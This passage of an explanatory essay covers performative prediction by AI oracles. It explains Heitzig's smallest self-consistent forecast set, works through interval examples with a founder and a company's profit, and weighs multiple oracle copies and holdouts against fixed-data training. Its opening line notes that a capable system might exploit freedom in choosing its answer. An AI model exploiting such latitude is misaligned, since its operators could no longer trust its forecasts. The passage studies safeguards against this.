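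Heitzig wants to remove the choice altogether, because a capable system might learn to exploit any freedom in how it picks. His oracle reports a set of probabilities. It is not enough to ask for the smallest set that contains the result of announcing it. The set containing only 0.1 meets that condition, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would have to choose again. He therefore imposes a stricter condition. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set $C$. The set must satisfy

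$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}.$$

A reader may narrow the answer to any subset $C'$ and act on that. The answer must contain exactly the results this can produce. The empty set counts as a subset, and $f(\emptyset)$ is the probability if the oracle gives no answer. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports that one.

### Building the interval

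The calculation is simple if the answer must be an interval. It works if a higher forecast never lowers the outcome and announcing a range never produces an outcome outside those that the single numbers in the range would produce.

1. It estimates the probability if it says nothing. Heitzig sets this baseline at 0.40 for the founder.
2. It estimates what would happen if it announced that number. His formula for the founder's reaction gives 0.31.
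3. It repeats the step with each new number, which gives 0.23, 0.17, 0.14, 0.12 and so on, approaching 0.10.
4. It reports the interval from the baseline to the limit, here 0.10 to 0.40.

If the founder reads this interval and settles on 0.25, her chance of success becomes about 0.18, which is still inside the interval. If forecasts do not affect the outcome, the interval shrinks to a single number. The rule does not cover self-defeating forecasts, such as the traffic service's prediction of an empty road, but a smallest self-consistent set exists for those too.

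The interval from 0.10 to 0.40 leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because someone who starts from 0.40 and keeps revising the forecast never reaches them. Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every single-number forecast that would come true. For the founder, that interval runs from 0.10 to 0.90, which favors none of the three forecasts but tells her little.

Real reactions may violate the second condition. In Heitzig's own simulation, a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success back towards 0.40. The smallest set is then an interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus some isolated points above it, which would be an awkward answer to give an investor.

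### When several copies give intervals

Heitzig's function $f$ takes one report as input. He does not discuss other copies, but their consequences can be worked out from his construction.

It helps that identical copies with identical estimates report the same interval, but their answers can be wrong if each copy accounts only for the effect of its own conversation. Telling one person that the chance is 0.40 changes almost nothing, so the copy treats the question as independent of forecasts and reports the single number 0.40. If 5,000 investors hear that number from 5,000 copies, the chance falls to 0.31. Each copy therefore has to estimate the combined reaction to all the copies' answers.

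Other copies can also shift the baseline. In the example of the company with a base profit of 10, a lone oracle reports an interval from 10 to 17.5. If readers act on the midpoint of the newest interval they have seen, 13.75, the company earns 15.25. That is now the profit if a second oracle stays silent, so the second oracle reports 15.25 to 17.5. A third reports about 16.8 to 17.5. An operator could easily mistake the narrowing intervals for better forecasting, even though the later ones exclude the clean profit of 10.

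Small disagreements matter most near the founder's precarious forecast of 0.8. An oracle that estimates her baseline at 0.79 reports 0.10 to 0.79, and one that estimates it at 0.81 reports 0.81 to 0.90. These intervals do not overlap, even though the estimates differ by less than a language model's forecasts typically vary between runs. The construction protects a reader who narrows one interval, but it does not protect an investor who has read a different interval from the founder. Heitzig's wider variant avoids this disagreement because both oracles would report 0.10 to 0.90.

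Fybish and Susnjak report that several models forecasting the same market can produce unstable dynamics. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the equilibrium that such a system reaches if it settles, in which each model fits the data that its use helps to create. That equilibrium need not be close to the clean outcome.

### What each approach costs

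In the example of the company with a base profit of 10, the approaches differ even when they all work as intended. The table assumes a single predictor with an accurate model of the company and, in the last two rows, of how readers respond.

| Approach | What the public reads | Profit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding some forecasts and training on those outcomes | 10 | 13 |
| Fixed data, with a forecast that stays correct once released | 17.5 | 17.5 |
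| An interval for the world in which people read it | 10 to 17.5 | 15.25, if readers act on the middle |

The holdout's forecast is wrong after publication, but it estimates what the company would earn without any forecast. Holdouts also leave users without answers to some questions and require operators to coordinate their random draws. But for anyone who needs the untreated risk, such as the clinicians treating pre-eclampsia, the holdout's forecast is more useful than the other two answers.

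With fixed training data, operators can answer every question and do not have to coordinate with each other during a run, but the predictor learns nothing from events after its data end. Operators can put recent news into a query, but that news already reflects released forecasts. They also need a way to turn the world's text into properly labelled records, and Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this step but no finished method. Their design does not start from an existing language model, so developers would have to train a new one.

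The interval avoids false precision, but it can be too wide to use, and calculating it requires knowing how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because outcomes are observed only for the answer actually given. One end of his interval is the event's probability when the oracle gives no answer, which is also what a holdout measures. Operators could estimate it from data recorded before the first release, but those data become outdated. For a more current estimate, every copy would have to withhold answers to the same subset of questions.
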